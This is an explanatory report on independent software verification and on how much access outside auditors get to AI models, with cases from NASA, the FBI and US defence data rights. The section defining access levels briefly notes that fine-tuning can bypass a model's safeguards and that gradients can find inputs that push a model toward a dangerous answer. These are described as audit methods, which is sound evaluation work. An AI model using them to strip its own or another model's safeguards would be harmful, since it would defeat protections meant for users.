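# Verifiers' dependence on developer-supplied material and the case for white-box access in AI audits

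## Independent verification and the kinds of access a verifier can have

Independent verification and validation (IV&V) means having software checked by people outside the team that built it. Governments pay for it when a software failure could kill someone or waste a very large sum. NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, a page of the agency's engineering handbook, lists the projects that must have it: human spaceflight, projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime, projects with significant radioactive content, and a second tier of cheaper but important missions. In recent years, outside auditors have started to do similar work on AI models. Like software verifiers, they have found that the people who built the system decide how much of it anyone else can see.

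IV&V involves three parties. If a town wants new parking meters, the town is the acquirer, because it specifies what the meters' software must do and will have to use the result. The firm that writes the software is the developer (NASA's word is "provider"). A second firm, which had no part in writing the software, checks it and is the verifier.

Verification compares a product with its written specification. Suppose a town council specifies that its parking meters charge two dollars an hour between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. A verifier can confirm that a meter charges two dollars at ten in the morning and nothing at seven in the evening. But if parking in the town has always been free on Sundays and nobody on the council thought to mention it, the meters will charge on Sundays, and verification will find no fault because they meet the specification. Validation would find the fault because it compares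 the software with what the town intended. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) summarizes verification as "you built it right" and validation as "you built the right thing".

Both activities can start before the product is finished. A verifier who read the specification before anyone wrote code could have caught the Sunday mistake when fixing it meant changing one line of text, and NASA wants IV&V to start early for this reason. Another handbook page, NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, warns that some people use IV&V to mean only independent testing, while others mean analysis across the whole life of the project. The difference matters for access because a verifier who only tests the finished meter needs much less from the developer than one who reviews the design.

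NASA argues for outside verifiers on the grounds that development teams "cannot be completely objective when reviewing their own work". Most developers have their own testers, but those testers are part of the team, and the product is in some sense theirs. The agency points to the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, where new analysts with new tools found problems well after the systems had gone into operation, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. The developer's staff outnumbers outside verifiers by orders of magnitude, so the verifiers can't examine everything. They have to identify the riskiest parts of the software and concentrate on those.

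### What "independent" covers

NASA defines the independence of a verifier by three parameters.

Technical independence means that the people analyzing a system took no part in developing it. They form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system deals with it, which lets them notice subtle errors that the developers overlooked.

Managerial independence means that the verifiers belong to a different organisation from the developers and the program's managers. They choose which parts of the software to examine, how, and on what schedule. They report their findings to the program's managers without first getting the developer's approval.

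Financial independence means that somebody outside the development organisation, not necessarily the verifier, controls the verifier's budget, so that the developer can't end an awkward inquiry by cutting off the money. The handbook adds that the verifier must not be part of a company associated with the developer.

The three conditions cover who the verifiers are, whom they answer to and who pays them, but not what information they get. The second firm in the parking example could meet all three. Its staff never worked on the meters, it has separate owners, and the town pays it from a separate budget. It is free to decide that the riskiest part of the program is the routine that handles the change from winter to summer time. But if the developer doesn't hand over that routine, the firm can't examine it and can only test the meters from the outside, by putting coins in.

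NASA addresses access to information in other clauses, which make providing it someone else's duty. The verifier must base its conclusions on "evidence found in software development artifacts", meaning any products of development that can serve as evidence, such as requirements documents, designs, code or test results. The software project is responsible for supplying what the verifier needs. The project manager must require the developer to give NASA its software products, change records and known defects in electronic form, along with the source code in a form that NASA can modify. A fully independent verifier can therefore still get nothing if these other parties don't do their part.

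A technically independent verifier is supposed to reach its own understanding of the system, but NASA expects that understanding to start from concept studies and requirements that the development team provides. Verifiers also run their own tests, and must do so for every software requirement connected with a hazard, but the developer supplies the copy of the software they test.

Sometimes the developer picks the verifier. NASA's own IV&V Facility does the work for most missions, but the agency may let a developer hire a third party, which is then under contract to the developer and not to NASA. It is unclear how this fits with financial independence. NASA devised a separate surveillance team to monitor the relationship in such cases. One suggested task for the team is to make sure the verifier has the artifacts and tools it needs. The handbook lists two symptoms to look for: a task that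 is repeatedly delayed and a verifier who keeps requesting the same access.

### The parts of an AI model

In AI, the developer is the company that trains the model, and people usually call the verifier an auditor or evaluator. Often there is no acquirer, meaning a government body that ordered the system and can use the contract to require access.

The material an auditor might ask to see is also less familiar than source code. Suppose a company has built a language model to answer customers' questions about medicines, and an auditor wants to know whether it will ever recommend a dangerous dose. The model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

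Four terms come up constantly in arguments about access:

- Weights are the numbers inside the function, billions of them in a large model, which the developer's training process sets and which determine what comes out for any given input.
- Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes from one particular input on the way to its output.
- A gradient is a list showing how much some chosen quantity would change if each weight moved slightly, so that for the probability *p* of a dangerous answer and a weight *w*, the entry is ∂*p*/∂*w*.
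- Fine-tuning is a further round of training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which changes the weights and with them the model's behaviour.

Developers use gradients to train models, but an auditor can also compute them with respect to the input to find which changes of wording would push the medicine model towards a bad answer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models with public weights, lists fine-tuning among the ways to bypass built-in safeguards, which makes it useful to an auditor but also a concern for the developer.

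### Four kinds of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues took the terms black-, grey- and white-box from security and software testing and added a fourth, "outside-the-box".

With **black-box** access, also called "query-only" access, the auditor of the medicine model can write questions, send them to the model and study its answers, but can't examine its internals.

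Query-only access limits an auditor to inputs and outputs, but how much it includes can vary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several extras under black-box access in its taxonomy. An auditor might get a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, see the reasoning text the model produces before its answer, or switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. With the filters off, our auditor could find out whether the model itself avoids dangerous doses or whether a filter has been catching them.

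**Grey-box** access gives the auditor limited information about the model's inner workings. Casper and colleagues give the examples of some of the activations, the embeddings (the lists of numbers into which a model first converts its input) and the probabilities behind each choice of word. Suppose the auditor asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult, and the model correctly answers 4 grams. An auditor who can see the probabilities might notice that "4" had 0.98 and "40" had 0.01. If the software picks words in proportion to those probabilities, about one customer in a hundred would read a lethal figure. A query-only auditor could discover this by asking repeatedly, but the chance of missing it in *n* attempts is 0.99ⁿ, or about 37 per cent after a hundred attempts.

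**White-box** access is full access to the system: weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Our auditor could use gradients to search for phrasings that make "40" more likely, examine the activations to find what leads to the error, or fine-tune the model on a few examples to see whether it has dangerous knowledge that doesn't normally appear in its outputs.

Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, which they class as a very light shade of grey-box access. The auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights. Casper and colleagues count it as otherwise permitting every technique that white-box access does. Although the two requests are easy to confuse, an auditor can therefore ask to work with a model's internals without asking for a copy of them.

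**Outside-the-box** access is access to information about how the developer built and deployed the system: methods, source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results. The medicine auditor might learn that the training data included an outdated dosing manual, or that the company's own testers had already seen wrong doses for children. This information can range from a "model card", a short summary of a model, to the complete record of training and testing.

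Outside-the-box access is separate from white-box access rather than a level above it. An auditor could have the training data and no way to query the model, or the reverse. For example, anyone with sufficient hardware can download an open-weight model's weights and have white-box access to it, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats training data, code, evaluation tools and documentation as further things that a developer may share along with the weights.

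The term "white-box" can mislead readers used to conventional software, where it means testing with access to the source code. Casper and colleagues class source code as outside-the-box access, because the code that trains and runs a model is separate from the weights that training produces. Most of the documents and records that NASA requires from its developers would fall into the same category.

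The field also hasn't settled on one set of definitions. Charnock and colleagues use the same three categories but count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box. They reserve white-box for auditors who can also change the loss function, the formula that scores a model's output during training. They treat information about the model and the time allowed for the evaluation as two separate matters. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, defines the terms differently. Its white-box access includes the training data and the process that produced the model, while its grey-box access means usage logs and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question) without the weights. Under that definition, an investigator with the medicine model's logs and nothing from inside it would have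 grey-box access. Under Casper and colleagues' definitions, the same investigator would have some outside-the-box access and possibly no access to the model at all. Anyone reading "grey-box" in an audit report therefore has to check whose definition the auditor used.

The kind of access people get tends to depend on how close they are to the company. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists white-box access as typical for a developer's internal teams, grey-box for trusted third-party auditors, either of these for regulators, and black-box for outside researchers and ordinary users.

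### The dispute over access

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe a dispute in which outside auditors ask for more access to models and companies resist, citing trade secrets and privacy. They called it unresolved in November 2026.

Both camps have reached for the comparison with ordinary software. Casper and colleagues invite readers with a computing background to think of a query-only audit as an attempt to judge a program without reading or modifying its source code. Google drew the opposite lesson in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act: there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and the company's example was auditing inputs and outputs. (Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.)

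Government programmes have long relied on verifiers who can examine only what a contractor provides. Does that experience justify asking for more than query-only access to AI systems?

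## What verifiers need from the developer, and what each item lets them check

NASA ties most of a verifier's duties to particular kinds of artifact. Section 4.4.2 of its software assurance standard has 49 numbered clauses, which run roughly from a system's conception to its maintenance (clause 20 here means 4.4.2.20). NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) tells verifiers to keep three questions in mind throughout: whether the software will do what it is supposed to do, whether it will do anything it is not supposed to do, and whether it will respond as expected under adverse conditions. Testing a finished product can show that it does its job, but it is a poor way to rule out unwanted behaviour, because nobody can try every input and every failure.

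### One safety requirement, from concept to test

Take an invented spacecraft with a tank of propellant that would freeze without a heater. If the heater sticks on, the tank could burst.

The project begins with concept documents, which describe what the system is for, how people will operate it and why the designers chose one approach over another. Verifiers use them to check that the planned functions suit the planned operations (clause 18), that the studies behind major decisions support those decisions (clause 19) and that the project has traced known hazards to requirements (clause 20). For example, if the plan is for a spacecraft to contact the ground only once a week during an eight-month cruise, a verifier can infer that the software must handle a stuck heater by itself. Without concept documents, the verifier could still compare the code with the specification but would have little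 basis for judging whether its requirements are the right ones.

The project then writes a requirement that the software shall cut power to the heater within one second if either of the tank's two temperature sensors reads above 45 °C. Verifiers check, among other things, that requirements are complete, consistent and testable (clause 22), and that they control the known hazards without creating new ones (clause 25). The word "either" covers a sensor that fails and reads low. But a sensor that fails and reads high would keep the heater off permanently and the propellant would freeze, so the verifier would ask for another requirement to prevent this. A tester who had never seen the requirements could see the heater switch off at 45 °C but couldn't tell whether that was correct.

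The next item is the design. The architecture divides the work among components, and the detailed design specifies what each component does and what it passes to the others (clauses 26 to 30). On this craft, one component reads the sensors and passes a single figure, "tank temperature", to another that controls the heater. A verifier should question this interface, because the requirement depends on two readings and the first component passes only one number. Without the design, a verifier would have to wait for the finished code and work out the structure from that.

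The programmer averaged the two sensors' readings. If one sensor sticks at 20 °C while the tank is at 60 °C, the average is (20 + 60) / 2 = 40 °C and the heater stays on. The tank would have to pass 70 °C before the software reacted. Verifiers find this kind of error by comparing the code with the requirements (clause 39). According to NASA's note on that clause, the comparison should also turn up behaviour that nobody specified. Verifiers also run analysis tools over the source code (clause 37) and check that the project has identified all the open-source software it used (clause 34). Someone without the code can only sample what the software does, so they cannot tell whether it contains anything extra.

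The developer's test plan for this requirement called for heating both sensors to 50 °C and confirming that the heater went off within a second. The software passed because the average of two equal readings is the same as either reading. Clauses 40 to 45 cover test plans, procedures and results, and clause 42 requires verifiers to check that the tests have pass criteria for abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. A verifier with the plan would see that no test gives the two sensors different readings. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise (clause 45) wouldn't have revealed the problem, since this test runs the faulty line. A verifier told only that the software passed couldn't tell that the test was inadequate.

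Engineers call this linking of hazard to requirement, design, code and test "tracing". Verifiers trace forwards to find requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and backwards to find code that matches no requirement. Checking a link requires the artifacts at both ends, so a verifier without the design can't check whether it meets the requirements or whether the code follows it.

Verifiers also need records of defects and changes because they must assess changes for new risks (clause 10) and make sure that the project deals with the defects they report (clause 15). The heater's change log might show that a programmer introduced the average to stop false alarms from a noisy sensor. The verifier would then know that undoing the change would bring the alarms back, and would know to check any other code that uses the same average. A finding about one version may not hold for the next, and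 without these records the verifier can't easily tell whether it does.

Verifiers need the flight computer or a simulation of it to run the independent tests that NASA requires for hazards (clause 46), because they have to feed the software false sensor readings and time its response. Without either, they can read the code but can't confirm the one-second limit by experiment. *Adaptive Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Reduces Risk of Software Impacting Safety*, by Whitman and Starn, describes the simulator that verifiers use for Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. It runs the actual flight and ground software for the rocket, the crew capsule and the launch site together, and verifiers can inject faults to see how the combined system responds. They also need the legal right to use that software.

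Testing of this kind is a small part of IV&V. A tester who thought to set the two sensors apart would find the heater fault, but only once there was software to run. Analysis throughout the project offered chances to catch it in the design, the code and the test plan.

Verifiers also need answers from the engineers. NASA expects verifiers to work with the development team to understand the evidence (4.4.1.5) and to take part in project reviews and inspections (clauses 5 and 7). But an explanation of an artifact can't replace the artifact. If the verifier asks about the average, an engineer might reply that a separate thermostat cuts the power at 55 °C anyway. That answer could save a week of work, but it could also be out of date, so the verifier still has to find the thermostat in the design and in a test result. Verifiers who have the artifacts but can't question the engineers may report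 faults that an engineer could have quickly explained.

### The FBI's Virtual Case File

The Aerospace Corporation had that trouble in 2004. The FBI had hired the contractor SAIC in June 2001 to write software for its agents, which became the Virtual Case File, a replacement for the bureau's old system for managing investigations. The first version, Delivery 1, was due in December 2003, according to *FBI VCF*, a House Appropriations report. In 2004, with the project in difficulty, the FBI asked Aerospace, a nonprofit that mainly serves the Air Force, whether Delivery 1 met its requirements and whether to keep all of it, part of it or none of it. Aerospace delivered its report on 21 January 2005, and two weeks later Pulliam (2005), in *Testimony of Mr. Gary P. Pulliam*, summarised it for a Senate subcommittee on the company's behalf.

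Aerospace concentrated on access control (who may see what) and workflow, two areas that mattered to the FBI. It assessed all 22 of the system-level requirements it identified for access control and 52 of the more than 120 for workflow. Its analysts also reviewed 191 modules written in Java, 42 that generated web pages and all 667 modules of database code in four functional areas, and compared them with the design documents and SAIC's own coding standards. Their direct contact with SAIC consisted of a one-day site visit and a one-day design review.

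The tracing turned up serious gaps. The software design document omitted 57 of the 111 database modules for workflow. Some workflow requirements had no test assigned to them, and a spot check suggested that others had no code. Some Java modules contained unfinished or unused code, which nobody could validate because its purpose was unknown.

Aerospace could also estimate how slow the finished system would be. SAIC had tested the database with far fewer records than the FBI needed and without the security feature that added access checks to every query, but some of the simplest transactions had still missed their time limits. Pulliam testified that with hundreds of millions of rows and the security feature running, the worst responses would take thousands of percent longer than the requirements allowed.

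FBI agents trying out the software would have missed most of this. The FBI planned a pilot for early 2005, but the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005) noted that it would cover only workflow and run alongside the old system. Agents could have reported that a form went to the wrong supervisor, but they couldn't have discovered from the screen that half the modules behind it were missing from the design document, or that another contractor would struggle to take over the code. A small pilot also wouldn't have revealed the slowness at full scale.

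Aerospace did not get the results of SAIC's testing, apart from the database performance tests, so it had to infer whether the software met users' requirements. The fuller text in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-76* describes Delivery 1 as a system "whose true capability is unknown and may be unknowable" without substantial further work. Aerospace recommended, subject to further studies, discarding Delivery 1 and starting again with commercial software. It also stated flatly that Delivery 1 did not adequately meet its requirements, which is hard to reconcile with its admission, in the same text, that it could not fully determine which requirements the software satisfied. Aerospace did have evidence of a shortfall in speed, from SAIC's own figures.

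According to Route Fifty's *Senators fume as FBI admits Trilogy foul-ups* (2005), Punaro, who testified for SAIC, objected in writing that Aerospace did not understand the project's uniqueness, complexity and scope well enough to evaluate the product. Pulliam had already conceded a similar point, that reviewers working from documents treat any ambiguity as a negative finding, even if a short conversation would have resolved it, so the system can look worse than it is. Aerospace tried to correct for this by visiting SAIC, judging the work against published standards, and reading code as well as documents.

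The finding that the software would be very hard to maintain looks solid despite the objection, because no conversation would have put the 57 missing modules into the design document. The judgement on requirements is weaker, and SAIC's test results might have changed it in either direction. The FBI terminated the Virtual Case File on 8 March 2005. Newswise (2005) reported that the bureau had scrapped a $170 million project and written off $105 million worth of code.

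### The Space Shuttle's flight software

Aerospace became involved only after the money was gone. The Space Shuttle's verifiers worked alongside the developers for years, and their recorded findings are the best evidence here that independent verification and validation (IV&V) catches dangerous errors.

IBM wrote the Space Shuttle's primary flight software and Rockwell wrote the backup. After the 1986 Challenger accident, a review committee found that IBM was also doing the "independent" checking of its own software. In May 1988 NASA gave that work to another firm, Intermetrics. By 1992 the Shuttle office wanted to end the work, which cost $3.2 million a year, because it considered the software and the developers' own checks mature enough. NASA asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, whether it still needed the verifiers.

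The council's committee answered in July 1992 that it did, and gave its reasons in an interim report included in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993). The verifiers had written or prompted 37 error reports since their contract began. Twelve of the errors were Severity 1, meaning they could have destroyed the Shuttle or killed its crew. Three more were potentially as serious, but existing safeguards, such as operating procedures, ruled out the conditions for them. The developers' own checks had missed several of the Severity 1 errors.

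Four of the Severity 1 reports concerned how the primary and backup software worked together. One described a scenario that could have shut down all the main engines. The other three described errors that could have caused the loss of the orbiter and crew if the astronauts had needed the backup during a launch abort.

These verifiers had far more to work with than Aerospace did. They evaluated proposed changes and error reports, talked to the developers routinely and took part in the board that made the final decisions on software changes. They had their own tools for comparing versions of the source code and checking how data items depended on one another. They had also had time to learn the system, so a new team with the same files would not have given NASA the same service. IBM estimated that a new employee needed at least two years to understand the flight software adequately, and the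 Intermetrics staff averaged 6.7 years on Shuttle systems.

IBM, Rockwell and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center all objected to the committee's statement that the development process was "not adequate without IV&V". Each felt that the evidence did not support this for its own part of the work, and IBM also complained of inaccurate or misleading statements. The committee replied that they had misread a judgement on the process as a whole, and it stood by the statement. The four interface errors support the committee, because IBM and Rockwell could each have been right about their own checks while errors at the interfaces between their parts of the work went undetected.

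The developers also worried that readers would think the committee had found mistakes in the document that specified the interface. The committee explained that it had not considered that document and was concerned with errors in how the software implemented it. The critics were better informed on a smaller matter, the number of separately compiled units in the Shuttle's software. The committee had understood that there were about 400, and learned after publication that the number was closer to 1,500.

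The evidence has bigger problems. The severity grades don't account for how likely an error is to occur. NASA had told the committee not to evaluate Intermetrics' performance. The committee called this restriction difficult because the case for continuing rested partly on the firm's abilities. The committee also didn't estimate how many of the errors the developers would have caught later themselves.

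In May 1992, the crew of the Shuttle Endeavour nearly had to abandon the rescue of a satellite. The software that calculated the rendezvous held the Shuttle's position and velocity at one numerical precision and the limits on the calculation at another, so it could not reach a solution. The committee cited this as a warning against complacency. But the error entered the software in the 1991 update, when Intermetrics was still checking functions that included on-orbit guidance and navigation, so the verifiers evidently missed it too.

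The committee's argument on cost still holds. NASA put the price of Endeavour, the replacement for Challenger, at about $2 billion, which would have paid for the verifiers for 625 years, so they did not need to prevent many accidents to be worth their cost. But the committee also said that nobody could accurately assess the risk of a software accident, so the comparison can't show how much the verifiers reduced that risk.

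### Has anyone measured the benefit?

NASA made IV&V a permanent programme in 1993. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014) audits the programme's spending but gives no figure for its worth. It does not count the defects that verifiers had found or estimate what those defects would have cost. In the 2013 fiscal year the programme cost $37.5 million, of which $25.2 million went on IV&V itself and the rest on buildings and running costs. For 2014, NASA identified 17 projects that needed IV&V and could afford it for 13.

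The auditors did describe one project that went without IV&V, the software of a communications satellite called TDRS-K. NASA identified it as a candidate in 2009 but didn't have the money. The project's managers arranged extra checking that was technically, but not managerially or financially, independent of the developers. After launch, the software let noise from a gyroscope interfere with the satellite's operation, and controllers had to send up a correction. The IV&V programme had listed "achieving orbit" as a high-risk software capability and could have examined the code that controlled the gyroscope. Still, the auditors wrote that there was "no certainty" that it would have found the fault. They were right to be careful, because a single failure in a project without IV&V is very weak evidence unless we know the failure rates of projects with and without it.

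The newer figures from Artemis instead score verifiers' "confidence" in each function of the software. Whitman and Starn, who work for SAIC as contractors to the IV&V programme, describe a team of about a hundred people. The score rises as verifiers complete more analyses and use more rigorous methods, and falls when they find defects. Whitman and Starn warn that it does not measure reliability or an actual failure rate. Their chart shows high-risk areas shrinking over the course of the Artemis I mission, but this mostly reflects work done, and the chart would look much the same if the software had been nearly free of defects from the start. They give no total of defects found.

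There is good evidence that IV&V finds serious errors, though it is old and comes largely from one programme. There is almost no evidence on how many accidents it prevents. These studies also don't separate the effect of access from the effects of skill, time and independence. None compared the number of errors found by a team with the source code and a comparable team with only the running program.

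Aviation has a similar problem. Aircraft software has long had to meet a standard called DO-178B, whose demands rise with the danger of a failure. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) judged it unlikely that industry would release data on how such software had performed in service, or that the data even existed, so it proposed an experiment instead. One team would verify an existing open-source program to Level D, the lightest of the four levels in the trial. Another would verify it to Level C and then add the work for Levels B and A in turn, so that researchers could compare the defects found at each stage with the effort required. The experiment was partly meant to protect the standard from cost-cutting, since people who don't know why it works could drop a step that matters.

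## Data rights: being entitled to see code and being able to use it

Aerospace could count the modules missing from the FBI's design document because it had both the document and the code. An acquirer that has paid for software can't always give its verifier both. Five things have to be in place first, and someone who says that a government "has the rights" to code could mean any one of them.

The verifier for the town with the parking meters wants to read the routine that handles the change from winter to summer time. For that to happen, the contract has to require the developer to deliver the source code, and the town has to have a copy, since a developer may fail to deliver what it owes. The town also needs a licence to use the code, because a US contractor generally keeps ownership of the software it writes and the government gets permission to use it. The licence has to let the town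 show the code to an outside firm, and somebody at the town hall has to decide to send it.

Suppose the town has the meters' code but lacks permission to share it. The contract called for the code, the clerk has a copy on disc, the town's own programmers may read and modify it, and the council has voted to send it to the verifier. But the licence covers only the town's employees, so the verifier can't have the code and has to go back to testing the meters by putting coins in them. The town can ask for wider permission, and the developer can charge for it or refuse.

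If the licence allows sharing but nobody tells the clerk to send the disc, the verifier still doesn't receive it. An email can fix this without any negotiation.

### Who paid for the code

In US defence contracts, the licence generally depends on whose money paid for the work, according to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. For software, the categories work roughly like this:

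| Licence | Who paid for development | What the government may do | Can an outside verifier see the code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | The government | Use, change and disclose the software for any purpose | Yes |
| Government purpose | Both | Use it freely inside government and share it outside for government work, but not for commercial use | Yes, if the verifier accepts a duty of confidentiality |
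| Restricted | The contractor | Run it on one computer at a time, keep backups and modify it | Only on the conditions described below |
| Specifically negotiated | Any mix | Whatever the two sides agree | Depends on the agreement |

Government purpose rights normally become unlimited rights after five years. Technical data, such as engineering drawings, has a similar set of licences, except that the one for privately funded work is called "limited rights". The Pentagon can negotiate for more than limited rights but may not accept less. Software that a company also sells to the public usually comes with the company's ordinary commercial licence.

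The funding test applies to each separable piece of a program. A contractor building a radar for the Pentagon might include a noise filter it wrote years earlier with its own money. The Pentagon could then have unlimited rights in most of the radar's code and restricted rights in the filter. A verifier tracing one requirement through the software might need both the filter and the rest of the code.

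A licence to use code doesn't oblige the contractor to deliver it. Defence contracts list the data to be delivered separately from the licence terms, so the Pentagon can have unlimited rights in code that it never ordered.

Under the defence rules in force until the end of January 2026, the Pentagon could show restricted software to a "covered Government support contractor", meaning an outside firm hired to give the government independent and impartial advice or technical help in overseeing a programme. That description fits a verifier fairly well. The contractor could not be affiliated with the developer, one of its main subcontractors or a direct competitor of either. It could use the code only for that job, and it had to sign a confidentiality agreement with the owner if the owner wanted one.

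The firm also needed the owner's consent to decompile the software, that is, to reconstruct readable source code from the version that runs on the machine. If the contractor had delivered only that version, a verifier could have had permission to use the software but no way to read it.

The clause numbers need checking against the individual contract, because DoD order 2026-O0036 has revised the part of the Pentagon's supplement to the federal procurement rules that governs their use (Part 227). Before the revision, clause 252.227-7014 defined the software licences, 252.227-7013 covered technical data, and 252.227-7025 set the duties of outsiders who received restricted material. *Restructured, Streamlined, Ready*, a notice for a webinar on the revision, dates it to 1 February 2026 and describes restructuring, consolidation and plainer language. Those changes don't sound like a reallocation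 of rights. For technical data, the allocation in any case rests on a statute, which a revised regulation can't repeal.

Civilian agencies such as NASA use a different main clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's 52.227-14, *Rights in Data-General* (2014). The government has been rewriting those rules too. The State Department's *DOS RFO Deviation Part 27*, an alert to the department's buyers, still lists the clause under its old number. But GSA, which buys for much of the civilian government, reports that the rewrite dropped a separate clause on commercial software licences. It also dropped a policy section on balancing the government's need for data against contractors' proprietary interests, on the grounds that no statute required it.

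The standard form of 52.227-14 lets a contractor withhold software it developed at private expense if it identifies what it is withholding and supplies "form, fit, and function" data instead. This data describes what the software does and how it connects to other components, but not how it works internally. A NASA project that wants its verifiers to see more has to arrange that in the contract.

### NASA's demand for source code

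NASA tells its project managers to do that for source code. In handbook guidance written for a previous edition of the rule, NASA says it wants the code for independent evaluations, checks, reviews and tests. It also wants to be able to investigate errors in operation, maintain the software after the original vendor has left, and reuse it on later projects, possibly with a different vendor.

"Electronic access" means NASA staff can get at the code without travelling to the contractor's premises, for example by secure file transfer or a secure remote connection. If firewalls make this impossible, the contractor may, as a last resort, supply the code on a disc or USB stick. NASA also asks for the executable version so its engineers can run the contractor's work through their own analysis tools.

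NASA's *SWE-040*, the handbook page on a broader requirement for software products, lists many other items a contract should cover, including the tools that turn source code into a running program, the development environment, test scripts and results, and models and simulations. A verifier who has the code but not the build tools may be able to read the code but not run it.

The same page compares ways of providing access. NASA can connect directly to the contractor's own document and code stores, which may be simplest. The contractor can instead set up a separate server for NASA, but then NASA sees only the files that someone has put there, and someone has to keep them up to date. Another option is to deliver the files on disc at agreed intervals. The direct connection has an advantage for a verifier because fewer people decide what to copy.

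The requirement doesn't cover standalone commercial packages, and if a contractor builds commercial or proprietary software into a product for NASA, the project has to negotiate access to that part. The handbook also warns that contractors may resist giving any electronic access. It recommends settling intellectual property, licensing and copyright in the contract's statement of work, and claims, rather optimistically, that sufficient language there can "eliminate" the problems.

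### The contractors' case

Contractors have a reasonable argument, and NASA's guidance concedes part of it. Vendors often reuse their own source code when they write software for a new NASA project, so the files NASA wants may contain work that NASA never paid for. If a company spent ten years and its own money on a guidance routine that it also sells elsewhere, a copy that reached a competitor could cost it far more than the NASA contract was worth. (AI companies make a similar argument about trade secrets.)

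The verifier might even be a competitor. SAIC, which developed the FBI's Virtual Case File, is now a verifier for NASA's Artemis missions. Neither job was improper, but a developer that hands its code to such a firm has to trust it not to use what it learned when it bids for the next contract. The Pentagon's ban on support contractors with ties to competitors addresses this worry, though in a small industry it must also exclude some of the people best able to do the checking.

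GAO reports that officials who don't yet know what a programme will need sometimes ask for more data rights than it turns out to require. This raises costs, and some contractors refuse to bid because they worry about their intellectual property. If the government wanted the right to give a privately funded design to other manufacturers, the contractor could fairly ask to be paid for the business it would lose.

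This argument is much stronger against letting a rival manufacture the product than against letting a verifier read the code, since a verifier only needs to analyse the software and report on it. Some contractors prefer to keep their code on their own website, behind their own access controls, which could satisfy both sides if the verifier can do the work there. Viewing files on a screen would not be enough, because NASA wants to run its own tools on the code.

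### The Space Station

NASA cites the International Space Station as an example of what happens without an agreement. According to Lesson 1130 in its lessons-learned database, NASA does not have access to the source code for everything its partners delivered to the station. The partners said that sharing it could compromise their contractors' proprietary data. The station was exempt from NASA's software rules because it predated them.

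A partner could therefore cooperate fully in running the station and still decline to supply code, because the secrets belonged to a company and not to the partner itself. NASA warns of a similar problem with subcontractors in its guidance. A main contractor and its suppliers often agree on access between themselves, but that agreement doesn't necessarily cover NASA.

NASA opened talks with all the partners about how much of the code its control centres needed to see to deal with faults in orbit. According to the lesson, it was unclear how much extra effort the talks had taken. The lesson describes no accident or fault that engineers failed to fix, so it is evidence of a weak bargaining position rather than of harm. The hardware was already part of a joint project when NASA began asking for the code, and refusing the hardware to get the code would have been expensive.

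### Five weapon programmes

American defence programmes have often been in the same position. GAO examined five weapons in service: the F/A-18 and F-35 fighters, the Littoral Combat Ship, the Stryker armoured vehicle and the Virginia-class submarine. The military depended on manufacturers for some maintenance of all five because it lacked technical data or the rights to use it.

On one Littoral Combat Ship, a hydraulic motor in a crane broke. The Navy had a qualified ship-repair firm available, but the firm would not repair the motor unless its manufacturer was present, and the manufacturer was busy for two and a half weeks. Shipyard officials told GAO that this was a short wait. F/A-18 maintainers have spent more than a decade trying to buy the rights to some radio-frequency cables and now take the cables from grounded aircraft.

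GAO chose programmes with known data-rights problems, so finding problems in all five does not show how common they are. A Pentagon survey of more than 200 programmes is better evidence. Half reported gaps in data or rights that hindered competitive buying or doing their own maintenance, and most said they could not overcome the obstacles. Nearly half also said the proposed price for the data or rights was not fair and reasonable. Those are the buyers' opinions, and GAO's own account is based on interviews with officials and maintainers. It lists none with the manufacturers, who might have described the prices differently.

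The Army tried repeatedly to get unlimited data rights for the basic Stryker vehicle and failed. In 2024 it gave the manufacturer a support contract without competition, at about $534 million over five years. But when it wanted a new medium-calibre gun system fitted to the vehicle, it told bidders while they were still competing that it would favour those who offered more generous data rights, and it got a complete technical package for that work. Officials across the Pentagon told GAO that the options for getting these rights are poor once production has ended.

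The F/A-18 programme bought a full technical package only with its last order of aircraft, through a specifically negotiated licence. The licence sorts the data into three groups. The government may give the first group to anyone. It may pass the second to another firm only after the manufacturer has had the first chance at certain work. The third group is the remaining 20 system specifications, which stay with the manufacturer, though a small number of programme officials may view them on request. An outside verifier who needed one of these specifications could not see it, even though those officials could. The manufacturer is now removing sensitive information from the specifications so that the programme can treat them like the second group.

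The F-35 contractor officially delivers data from its systems to the programme, but one official told GAO that the data is often out of date by the time the programme reviews it. Someone checking the delivered files could therefore work carefully on an outdated version. To see current data, the programme pays for access to the contractor's own systems, which leaves it dependent on the contractor to keep that access open. GAO recommended in 2014 that the programme write an intellectual property strategy, and the programme released one in July 2025.

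People who have the files may still be restricted in what they can do with them. Contractors mark each document with the restrictions they believe apply, and programmes have to check the markings. Two people on the F/A-18 programme sample 5 per cent of the documents in each delivery and reject the whole delivery if they find any error. They reject 80 per cent of deliveries because of improper markings.

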